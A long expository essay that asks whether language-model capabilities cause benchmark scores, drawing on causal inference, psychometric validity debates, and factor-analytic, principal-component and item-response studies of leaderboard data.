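# Do capabilities cause benchmark scores? Observational and interventional evidence about language models

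## What does it mean to infer a capability from a benchmark score?

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school math word problems. The model writes a short answer to each problem, and the answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. People who report that a model got 90% of the problems right often add that it "can reason mathematically". They mean that the model has a capability that is distinct from its score on any one test and that explains its score on GSM8K.

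Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly treat benchmark results and capabilities as the same thing. This is understandable, because hardly anyone cares about a particular set of word problems except as a way to tell whether the system can do mathematics. For example, Kearns notes, they may want it to file their taxes or teach their children.

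### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who infers from a score of 90% on a mathematics benchmark that a model "can reason mathematically" is making three claims. The score claim is that the model did well on this test. The generalisation claim is that it will do well on similar tasks. The causal claim is that a capability inside the model produced the score. A person can accept that a model solves every kind of mathematics problem, including hard ones, and still not know what in the model enables it to do so.

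Even the score depends on how the evaluator ran the test. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives several examples. If the limit on response length is too tight, the model runs out of room before it reaches its answer. Two programs that extract the final answer can assign different scores to identical text. The prompt also affects the score. So "90%" means 90% under a certain length limit, prompt and extraction rule, and the paper asks evaluators to state all of these. Anyone with access to the model can then check the score claim by running the test again.

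The generalisation claim covers more than the questions on the test. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of questions like them. If a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, the best estimate of both may be 90%, but the uncertainty differs. The standard error for generalized accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 94%. Two models can therefore differ reliably on the fixed test even when it is unclear which is better across the wider universe.

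That calculation assumes that the 200 questions are a fair sample. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together suffice. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on the test questions, the questions must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Even then, the inference covers only new questions from the same source, and "similar tasks" usually means more than that. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. Another team built a new test set for it by copying the original collection procedure. Models kept the same ranking on the new images but did about 11% to 14% worse, so their original scores were a poor guide to how often they would be right.

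*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction that is useful for the causal claim, between criteria and constructs. An evaluator can measure a criterion directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a textbook, but not a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. If a system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately, Salaudeen and colleagues think it reasonable to infer that it will also do well on the textbook questions, and much less reasonable to infer that it reasons like a human expert. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that claims about mathematical reasoning are commonly based on benchmarks that measure accuracy at answering maths problems.

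Salaudeen and colleagues also point out that an evaluator can use olympiad scores to make a prediction about the textbook in two ways. The first relies on the construct: the system does well on olympiad problems, so it can reason mathematically, so it will do well on the textbook. The second predicts one set of scores directly from the other. An evaluator who has seen the two sets of scores correlate across many models can use the second method without any view about what is inside those models. A successful prediction is therefore good evidence for the generalisation claim but little evidence for or against the causal claim.

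### Leaderboard data and latent variables

Most of the evidence about capabilities comes from leaderboard data, which are tables of many models' scores on several benchmarks. Kearns, for instance, uses the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the public OpenLLM Leaderboard. Developers chose each model's size and training for their own reasons, not as part of a planned experiment, and they may have released only the models that did well in their own tests.

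Analysts look for patterns in such tables with the help of latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that analysts estimate from scores they assume to depend on it. Psychologists do this with personality: they cannot read off a person's openness to experience, so they estimate it from answers to many survey questions. The simplest version has one latent variable:

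score = loading × latent variable + error

Each model has its own value of the latent variable, and each benchmark has its own loading, which measures how strongly its scores are related to that variable. The error term covers anything specific to one test or one run, such as a confusingly worded question.

Suppose scores are scaled so that the average model has 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If a mathematics benchmark has a loading of 0.8 and a model's latent value is 1.5, the equation predicts a score of 1.2. If the model actually scores 1.0, the error is −0.2. The equation also implies that benchmarks with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, provided the errors are unrelated to each other and to the latent variable. Analysts work backwards from the correlations they have, searching for loadings that would reproduce them.

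The calculation does not determine what the latent variable represents. An analyst who sees high loadings on the mathematics benchmarks may call it "mathematical ability", but that name is an interpretation. Kearns, who fits a more elaborate model of this kind, says that the results give no rigorous basis for claiming causality.

### Observing a variable and setting it

Scores on two benchmarks can rise and fall together because of a confounder, a variable that affects both. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 1995) gives the example of a patient who vomits after taking a drug. The cause may be the drug or the condition the doctor prescribed it for. For language models, an obvious candidate is scale, the size of a model or of its training. If larger models do better at both mathematics and history questions, the two scores will correlate even when neither skill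 contributes to the other.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" notation distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, explain it with ice cream sales and violent crime, which both rise in hot weather. P(crime | sales = low) is the probability of crime on days when sales happen to be low. These tend to be cool days, so there is less crime. P(crime | do(sales = low)) is the probability of crime if somebody forces sales down by shutting all the ice cream shops. Crime then stays at its usual level, because closing shops doesn't change the weather. Setting a variable from outside like this is called an intervention. It disconnects the variable from its usual causes, so if the intervention has no side effects, any change in the outcome must come from the variable.

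A barometer is a closer analogy for a test. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) contrasts seeing a low reading, which is evidence of rain, with setting the barometer to "low" by hand, which does not cause rain. Similarly, training a model on the answers to a benchmark raises its score but may not much change the ability the score was meant to measure.

We infer a capability from a score, but the causal claim is that the capability affects the score. It implies that if someone could raise or lower the capability and leave everything else alone, the score would rise or fall with it. In Pearl's notation, P(high score | do(capability = strong)) would be greater than P(high score | do(capability = weak)). A leaderboard doesn't record the capability itself or any intervention on it.

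Nor does a language model come with a dial for mathematical reasoning. What researchers can alter are the parts of the network:

- Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts; *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats them as what a network uses to carry out its computations.
- Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes for a particular input, and researchers can store them as a prompt runs, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes.
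- A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular computation, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines formally as a subgraph of the model's computational graph.

None of these is a capability by definition, so anyone testing the causal claim by changing a circuit must first argue that the circuit is related to the capability.

### How often benchmark papers support the link

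Benchmark builders are the people best placed to defend the step from score to capability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often they do. The study started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and an automated screen cut these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

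They studied construct validity, which they define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom sets a stricter standard, requiring that the attribute cause the scores.

| What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The article defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The article presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
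| The article compares results with other benchmarks for similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| The authors chose at least some items by convenience | 39.3% |
| The authors use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

About half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned contested terms, such as "harmlessness". Most articles (61.2%) described the phenomenon as a composite of several abilities, so a single total score can hide which of them a model lacks.

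Convenience sampling, or taking questions from whatever dataset is readily available, especially weakens the generalisation claim. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Because candidates sit it without calculators, its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on AIME would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The low rate of statistical testing makes comparisons less reliable, because without an estimate of uncertainty a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

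The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes articles that pointed to their use of real-world tasks or suggested that their design better captured what users want. Such points help show that a test is relevant, but not what produced the scores. The reviewers' questionnaire had no item on whether anyone had manipulated the capability and measured the effect on the score, so the review cannot show how many articles tested the causal claim. In the articles' favour, the reviewers found the claims consistent with the scope of the article's own definition in 435 of 453 recorded judgements. The weaknesses were mostly in the definitions themselves and the evidence linking them to the tasks.

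Bean and colleagues also assess GSM8K, the benchmark from the opening example. Its creators wrote the problems from scratch, used a large sample and reported variation over repeated runs. They attributed the difficulty to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, so a wrong answer can have at least three sources, but the creators did not analyse the errors. Models have also done markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because some of the original material was in their training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, but that people who read it as a test of logical reasoning need to justify that reading further. For the model with 90%, this conclusion supports the score claim and, less strongly, the generalisation claim. It does not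 address what inside the model produced the correct answers.

The percentages are somewhat uncertain, though only a very large error would turn 16% into a majority. Most articles had one main reviewer. On a random sample of 46 that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers academic practice through 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference.

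Leaderboards combine benchmarks like these and, unlike any single benchmark, show the scores of thousands of models side by side. Claims about general capabilities are based on the correlations among those scores. Which of the three claims does that evidence support: that the models scored well, that they will do well on similar tasks, or that a capability inside them produced the scores?

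## When can a capability be said to cause a score?

Whether leaderboard data can support the causal claim depends on what it would take for a capability to cause a score. Psychologists debated this question about human tests long before anyone tested a language model. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results.

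By this definition, GSM8K measures mathematical reasoning only if mathematical reasoning is a real attribute of language models and some models score higher because they have more of it. But "mathematical reasoning" might be a loose label for dozens of unrelated techniques, in which case there is no single attribute to measure. Or the attribute might exist, but the differences in scores might come from how much of the test each model saw in training.

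A high correlation doesn't satisfy the definition. A history benchmark might rank models almost exactly as GSM8K does without measuring arithmetic. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want people who validate a test to study how the attribute affects the scores, rather than how that attribute relates to others.

### Common causes and summaries

A latent variable can be related to scores in two different ways. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates them with dominance and socioeconomic status.

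A dominance questionnaire asks people whether they agree with statements such as "I try to control others". Psychologists assume that dominant people agree more often because they are dominant. This is a common-cause model, which psychometricians (specialists in psychological measurement) call reflective. The trait comes first and produces all the answers:

answer = loading × dominance + error

With socioeconomic status, the direction is reversed. Researchers record a person's income, education and neighbourhood, then combine them:

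status = weight₁ × income + weight₂ × education + weight₃ × neighbourhood + residual

A pay rise increases a person's status, but higher status does not cause the pay rise. Psychometricians call this kind of summary model formative. Status may still help predict something else, such as health, but the model does not require it to exist apart from the measurements.

An analyst may report a weighted sum of scores in both cases, so the difference is easy to miss until somebody intervenes. Suppose a developer trains a model on the leaked answers to one of three benchmarks, and the model's score on that benchmark rises from 60 to 90. The average of the three scores rises by 10 points. If "general ability" means that average, then it has risen by 10 points by definition. If general ability is a common cause of the three scores, it may not have changed, in which case the other two scores will stay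 the same. An increase in the common cause would raise all three scores, each in proportion to its loading.

The average column on a leaderboard summarizes the scores, and so does a principal component, a weighted sum that captures as much of the variation in the scores as possible. Someone who names such a number "general ability" and uses it to explain the scores is treating a summary as a common cause without arguing that it is one.

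Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists who use the common-cause model are committed to the latent variable being real. Suppose a test places John above Jane in intelligence. The theory allows that this ranking may be wrong, and can even give the probability that it is, but it can be wrong only if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. The model therefore makes sense only to someone who believes the attribute exists, and that belief could still be wrong.

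Researchers disagree about which model fits intelligence. On the traditional view, a general factor called g is a common cause of people's scores on many different tests. On a rival view, mutualism, abilities such as memory and language help each other develop, which is enough to make the scores correlate. *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) argues that if mutualism is correct, g is an index with no causal role, and searching for it in the brain or the genes is useless.

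### Differences between people and causes within a person

Even a correct common-cause model may describe only differences between people. Borsboom and colleagues imagine that John, whose intelligence is two standard deviations below average, takes a test that includes the question "2 + 2 = …". The fitted model gives a probability of 0.70 for a correct answer at his level. This could mean that John himself would get the question right 70% of the time, or that 70% of people at his level would always get it right and the other 30% never would. If each person takes the test once, both possibilities predict the same data.

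Applying a conclusion about the population to an individual such as John requires assuming local homogeneity, meaning that the model has the same form within each person as it has across people. This does not follow from the model's other assumptions. No one can test it either, because that would involve asking John the same question many times and erasing his memory after each attempt, an imaginary procedure that psychometricians call brainwashing.

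Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by Peter Molenaar and others that give reason to doubt the assumption. The simulated individuals followed models with different numbers of factors. A model with only one or two latent variables still fitted the population's data excellently, although it was wrong about most of the individuals.

They also describe how Einstein might continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, realises that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This explanation involves perception, memory and insight, but not intelligence. They conclude that intelligence, as the standard model defines it, explains why Einstein does better than other people but not how he arrived at 13.

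Height has the same effect within a person as between people. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the top shelf in the library, and so could a taller person who took his place. Intelligence may work the same way, but someone would have to show it. Until then, Borsboom and colleagues accept that differences in intelligence may cause differences in test scores across a population, but deny that the standard model supports the claim that John's intelligence caused John's score.

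The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected to this combination. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) summarises his objection. In Pearl's framework, a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one part of that population, and Weinberger takes this to mean at least one person. So anyone who thinks that variation in g causes variation in test scores must also think that there is at least one person whose scores would change if their intelligence changed.

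In reply, Borsboom points out that a position on a latent variable is relative. If John's g is 1, that means only that 84% of people are below him. We could therefore carry out do(g = 0) for John either by making him less intelligent or by leaving him alone and making everybody else more intelligent, so that the population mean rises from 0 to 1. In the second case, with the standard deviation still at 1, John's new position is (1 − 1)/1 = 0. If we also express his test score relative to the population, it falls just as the model predicts. Borsboom compares this to the 2014 Tour de France. Vincenzo Nibali would not have worn the yellow jersey if he had finished second, but he could have finished second because another cyclist rode faster.

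The same thing can happen on a leaderboard. In the earlier example, a model had a latent value of 1.5 and a predicted score of 1.2 on a benchmark with a loading of 0.8. If stronger models join the leaderboard and raise the mean of the latent variable by 1 without changing its spread, the model's latent value drops to 0.5 and its predicted score to 0.4. The model itself has not changed, and it still answers 90% of the GSM8K problems correctly.

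I think this shows that the reply, even if it succeeds against Weinberger, does not support the claim that a model got 90% because it can reason mathematically. That claim is about what produced the model's answers, and the arrival of other models did not affect those. Borsboom does not recommend the population-only reading either, because although it is logically possible, it makes little sense of research on, for example, the effect of antidepressants on depression. The causal claim about a language model therefore has to be about that model.

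### What copying and rerunning a model can settle

Language models make part of this problem much easier. Researchers can give a fixed version of a model the same question a thousand times, opening a new conversation each time so that it has no memory of the other runs. Psychometricians could only imagine doing this with people, by brainwashing them between repetitions.

Suppose 100 models have the same estimated ability and 70 of them answer a certain question correctly. A researcher can run each model on the question 50 times to find out whether every model succeeds about 70% of the time or whether 70 always succeed and 30 always fail. In the second case, the probability of 0.70 describes the group but no individual model. The result depends on the settings, because models usually pick each word partly at random. If that randomness is switched off, nearly every success rate will be close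 to 0 or 1.

Reruns cannot show that a capability caused the answers, because the capability is the same in every run. Borsboom and colleagues make this point about people, arguing that a constant cannot covary with anything and so cannot serve as a cause. Something has to change between runs. Because a model, unlike a person, can be copied, a researcher can alter one copy, leave another as it was, and give both the same test.

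A language model and a copy with altered parameters differ only in what the researcher altered, whereas two models on a leaderboard may differ in size, training data and much else. This matters more than whether the alteration counts as a change within one individual. It may not, since Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model by its architecture and parameters, which makes the altered copy a different model.

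Comparing a model with an altered copy doesn't show whether the alteration changed mathematical reasoning or something else that affects the score. It also doesn't show whether the alteration resembles the differences between models on a leaderboard. For instance, extra training might improve one model's arithmetic, while most of the differences in score between models come from how well they read the question.

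### The interventionist criterion

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, shares Pearl's view that causes are things we could intervene on to change their effects. On this view, a capability causes a benchmark score if some possible change to the capability alone would change the score.

The capability must be changed alone, because anything else that changes with it could also affect the score. For example, a training run might improve a model's reasoning and also teach it to put its final answer where the marking program reads it. If the score rises by five points, the better reasoning may have contributed all five or none. A clean intervention affects the score only through the capability, though steps between the two, such as the model's written working, are free to change.

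A change can be "possible" even if nobody can make it today. We can't move the Moon, for example, but we know what would happen to the tides if it moved. The word "some" allows for changes that don't affect the score. If a model already gets every problem right, better reasoning will not raise its score, but much worse reasoning would lower it.

The criterion is quite easy to satisfy. A model that lost its ability to read English would fail GSM8K, so that ability is a cause of its score. So a researcher who finds an internal property that affects the score still has to show that the property is mathematical reasoning.

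### Is a capability only a name for the behaviour?

Some definitions of a capability describe only a model's behaviour, so they don't identify anything that could cause its scores. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour. A model has it if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts is significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes in wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a regularity in behaviour across groups of similar questions. This is sensible for choosing new training data. A single wrong answer might come from ambiguous wording, so the paper looks for a pattern before it diagnoses a weakness.

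Suppose mathematical reasoning is just a high rate of correct answers to maths problems. Then "the model got 90% because it can reason mathematically" means that it got 90% because it usually gets such problems right. No intervention could change the success rate by changing the capability, because they are the same quantity.

The difficulty remains when capability is defined in Pearl's notation. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, defines "causal capability" as the probability of success at a task under an intervention on its prerequisites. Evaluators give the model correct results, false results or no results for the earlier steps, and compare its success rates. These are real interventions and can show which step a model is failing at, but they change the information the model is given. The capability is the resulting success rate,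 so in this setup it is an effect rather than a cause.

The objection is correct for these definitions, but there are others, and Harding and Sharadin give good reasons to want one that separates capability from performance. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he has not lost this ability. Likewise, a different prompt can greatly improve a language model's answers without any change to its parameters. Kevin could also succeed without the ability, by memorising the label of every vase in the test, or by sorting the vases by condition if the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

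If the capability can stay the same while the score changes, and the score can be high without the capability, then they are separate variables and one could cause the other. *The Master Key Hypothesis* also seems to need this distinction, because it separates "latent" capabilities, which prompting or internal changes can bring out, from absent ones, which require more training. If two models both fail at a task but the capability is latent in one and absent in the other, they must differ in something besides their current behaviour.

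Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". In their sense, a model tries to add when adding is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't require it to have a will. They offer a test for this. If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34 by adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to answer 57 to every question will fail the first half of the test.

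This is a better definition, but it still describes what a model would do, much as calling a glass fragile means that it would break if dropped. We say that a glass broke because it was fragile, but a manufacturer who wants fewer broken glasses has to change the material. Similarly, an intervention on a capability has to change whatever in the network makes the model succeed when it tries. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavioural tests cannot separate capabilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and that researchers may have to intervene on a model's internal representations to decide what best explains its output.

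They also accept that Kevin can detect forgeries if he uses a shortcut that gives the right answer for every vase. So two models might have the same capability because of different internal processes. If an experiment found the cause of one model's score, we could not assume that the other's score had the same cause.

### Is a circuit a cause or a part?

A different objection applies to circuits, which are obvious candidates for what lies behind a capability. A cause must be distinct from its effect, and a part is not distinct from the whole. Suppose a circuit carries the tens digit when a model adds two numbers. Its activity is part of the adding and does not cause it, just as moving your legs is part of walking and does not cause you to walk. A researcher who disables the circuit and finds that the model no longer adds has learned what adding consists of in that model, but has not found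 a cause of it.

The objection is sound as far as it goes, but the causal claim concerns the score, and the score is not part of the adding. The order of events helps here:

1. Before the test, the model has certain parameters.
2. When it receives a problem, it carries out a computation, and the circuit's activity is part of this.
3. It produces an answer, which the evaluator marks.

A circuit's activity is part of the model's computation, so it does not cause that computation, but it can cause the answer. Similarly, moving your legs is part of walking to the shop and also a cause of your arriving there. The parameters can be a cause too, since changing them before the test can change the score.

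The objection does rule out counting the circuit and the computation as two separate causes that act one after the other. It also gives a reason not to credit the whole capability with the effect of one part, since solving word problems requires more than carrying digits. The best candidate for the capability itself is therefore whatever lasting organisation of the parameters lets the model carry out suitable computations across the whole range of problems, rather than one circuit's activity on one problem. This organisation is distinct from the score, so the interventionist criterion can apply to it, but altering it without side effects is much harder than altering a single component.

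### Defining a capability by its relations

Because of these difficulties, some philosophers prefer not to make validity depend on causes. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) defends a 1955 account by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. In that account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other constructs and to observable results. A test is valid if its scores show the relations the network predicts.

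Freiesleben argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning, and that research on the insides of models has so far explained mostly narrow behaviours. A defender of the causal account could say that we should therefore stop attributing capabilities to language models, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because people successfully describe and predict what models do by attributing capabilities to them. The defender could instead identify capabilities with behaviour, but one kind of behaviour doesn't generally cause another, so this version of the causal account is much like the network account.

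Benchmark builders can also apply the network account. Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported theory of human cognitive abilities that places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. A reasoning score would be a weighted average of scores on tasks such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms. Researchers would then test the theory's predictions that this score correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. They can easily run another benchmark on the same model, whereas psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs.

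If a model scores extremely well on reasoning benchmarks and very badly on working memory benchmarks, either the benchmarks are poor or the theory of human cognition does not fit language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

Borsboom objects that such networks rarely pick out one attribute, because several attributes could have the same relations. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks may have been too sparse. A richer network would narrow the options, but scale could still confound the results by producing the predicted correlation between reasoning and working memory. Finding no correlation with emotional intelligence would be more informative, since scale would tend to raise that score too. Freiesleben accepts that agreement with a network does not meet Borsboom's causal standard, and claims only that it partly justifies using psychological terms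 for language models.

### Validating interpretations and uses

A third account starts from what people do with scores. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity has to cover the meaning of a score, the values implied in acting on it, and the social consequences of using it. Michael Kane later turned this general approach into a procedure, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt to benchmarks in four steps:

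1. State exactly what you want to infer from the score.
2. List the conditions under which the inference would be valid.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports, and check it again.

This account is attractive because the same score can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. A school that wants a model to mark arithmetic homework may need little more than a low error rate on similar problems. If it wants the model to teach, it also needs to know whether the explanations help children and which children the mistakes would harm, and finding the internal cause of the 90% score would not answer either question.

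Critics think this makes validity a property of the wrong thing. *The end of construct validity* points out that if validity reflects the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then measures of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed was released in burning, were valid until chemists refuted the theory. The interpretation that a test measures nothing could also be highly valid. Freiesleben adds that the approach gives little guidance on what a construct such as reasoning is, and that Kane himself thought claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

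These criticisms matter less if the accounts are about different things. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard them as complementary because the causal account is about what a valid measurement is, and the argument-based account is about how people can justify their conclusions. A school can have good grounds for using a model without knowing what caused its score, but those grounds are not evidence for the causal claim.

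For the model that scored 90% on GSM8K, the three accounts call for different evidence:

| Account | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Changing the model's mathematical reasoning, and nothing else that affects the score, changes the score | The score changes only when something else does, such as the model's memory of the test questions |
| Network of relations | Scores correlate with those on other reasoning tests and with working memory, but not with unrelated abilities | Two tests of the same task disagree, or the score correlates equally with everything |
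| Interpretation and use | Each condition behind the intended conclusion has support, such as good results on the homework the school will set | A necessary condition fails, or using the score causes harm that outweighs its benefits |

Analysts can compute many of the correlations in the second row from leaderboard data without new experiments, and they have used such correlations to estimate how many distinct capabilities language models have.

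## How are capabilities estimated from leaderboard data, and what has been found?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In the leaderboard data that Kearns studied, the average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. The correlation was as high as 0.93 for two tasks that both involve recalling details from a list, and as low as 0.11 for a task about sports and a puzzle about who is lying. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, finds a median correlation of 0.73 across a different set of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

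The small difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is a problem for inferring a specifically mathematical capability. Kearns argues that if scores on one mathematics benchmark predict scores on another no better than they predict scores on a history quiz, the data give no reason to speak of mathematical reasoning rather than of doing well on benchmarks in general. Analysts therefore ask how many latent variables they need to reproduce the correlations, mainly using factor analysis, principal component analysis and item response theory.

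### Factor analysis

The equation for a latent variable given earlier (score = loading × latent variable + error) has only one such variable. Factor analysis allows several, which analysts call factors:

B = LF + E

- B is the table of scores, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each language model.
- F contains each language model's value on each factor.
- L contains the loadings, one for each combination of benchmark and factor.
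- E contains the errors, and every benchmark has its own error variance.

Suppose a benchmark loads 0.6 on one factor and 0.5 on another, and a language model's values on the two factors are 1.0 and −0.4. The predicted score is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.4. If the factors are uncorrelated, together they account for 0.6² + 0.5² = 61% of the variance in the benchmark's scores. The other 39% is specific to the benchmark or is noise. Analysts call the 61% communal or shared variance, because other benchmarks that load on the same factors share it.

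Psychologists developed the method to analyze people's answers to test questions. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies it to language models, with benchmark tasks in place of test questions, and describes the analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive.

In an exploratory analysis, every benchmark may load on every factor, and the analyst then names the factors by their large loadings. In a confirmatory analysis, the analyst decides beforehand which benchmarks belong to which factor and sets the other loadings to zero, so the theory being tested can fit the data poorly. Exploratory analysts often choose the number of factors by parallel analysis, in which they generate tables of random numbers the same size as the real data table and keep only the factors that capture more variance than those from the random tables.

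### Principal component analysis

The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. In symbols, with W for the weights and T for the resulting component scores:

T = WᵀB, and therefore B = WT

With as many components as benchmarks, this reproduces every score exactly. Analysts usually keep only the first few, which reproduce the scores approximately.

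Unlike B = LF + E, this equation has no error term. If a language model loses marks on one benchmark because it formats its answers wrongly, factor analysis can attribute the loss to that benchmark's error, whereas principal component analysis can only spread it over the components. Discarding the small components leaves a remainder, but each discarded component is also a mixture of all the benchmarks, so the remainder is not an error specific to one benchmark.

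The choice between factor analysis and principal component analysis affects the percentages that analysts report. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor, they correlate at 0.56. The factor accounts for (0.64 + 0.49)/2 = 56.5% of their total variance. The first principal component accounts for (1 + 0.56)/2 = 78%, because it also includes variance specific to each test. Both percentages come from the same scores, so the higher one is not a better measure of how general the models' abilities are.

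A component also cannot cause the scores, because it is only a summary of them. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, gives the "Big Five" personality traits as an example of mistaking components for causes. Psychologists who ran principal component analyses on personality tests often obtained five components, and some then described these as biologically based tendencies with causal powers. When a confirmatory five-factor model did not fit data from tests designed around those components, researchers concluded that confirmatory factor analysis was at fault. Borsboom argues instead that testing whether a trait causes the scores requires at least a common-cause model, such as a factor model.

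### Item response theory

Factor analysis in its usual form assumes a straight line: each extra unit of ability adds the same amount to the score. That cannot hold near 0% or 100%. Item response theory, which educational testers developed so that they could compare students who had sat different exams, uses an S-shaped curve instead. For one multiple-choice question, the probability of a correct answer is

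p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The slope α measures how sharply the question separates abilities just below β from those just above it, and c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 with four options. If α is 1 and β is 0, a language model with an ability of −4 has a 26% chance of answering such a question correctly, barely better than guessing. At an ability of 0 the chance is 62.5%, and at 2 it is 91%.

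This equation treats ability as a cause of the answer, so item response theory is also a common-cause model. Analysts estimate the abilities and the question parameters together from a table of right and wrong answers. Because every question has its own parameters, they can also find questions with unusual answer patterns. For example, if strong models fail a question more often than weak ones, the answer key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the method to audit 20,986 questions with 114 language models from 2023 to 2026, including frontier models.

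An estimated difficulty is more convincing when it agrees with something outside the leaderboard data. *BRIDGE* (2026) fits a version without the guessing term and finds that a task's estimated difficulty closely tracks how long people take to complete it. This is good evidence that the scale orders tasks sensibly, but it does not show why some language models do better on the long ones.

### The first fits: three factors, then one

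Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, were the first to apply factor analysis to language models. They analysed the scores of 29 models, released between June 2021 and January 2023, on 34 tasks from the HELM benchmark collection. Their exploratory analysis produced three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark loaded on the reasoning factor, but so did BBQ, which tests for social bias.

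Comprehension accounted for the largest part of the shared variance, 33%. As Kearns notes, it correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so it may partly measure model size. The factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is best and psychologists usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit from so few language models, and they warned that the factors depend on which tasks the analysis includes.

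Ruan and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict scores rather than explain them. They applied principal component analysis to 77 models and 7 benchmarks and used the first three components as a "capability vector", s. Their observational scaling laws, as Kearns sets them out, have two steps:

s ≈ t × log(training compute) + v

score ≈ σ(β·s + α)

The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. Models from the same family, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, share t and v, which describe how efficiently that family turns computation into capability. The first component captured about 80% of the variance, and the first three together captured 96.7%. Ruan and colleagues used the scores of weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks, and did so more accurately than predictions based on computation or parameter counts. The components could support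 these predictions by summarizing the scores, even if they did not cause them.

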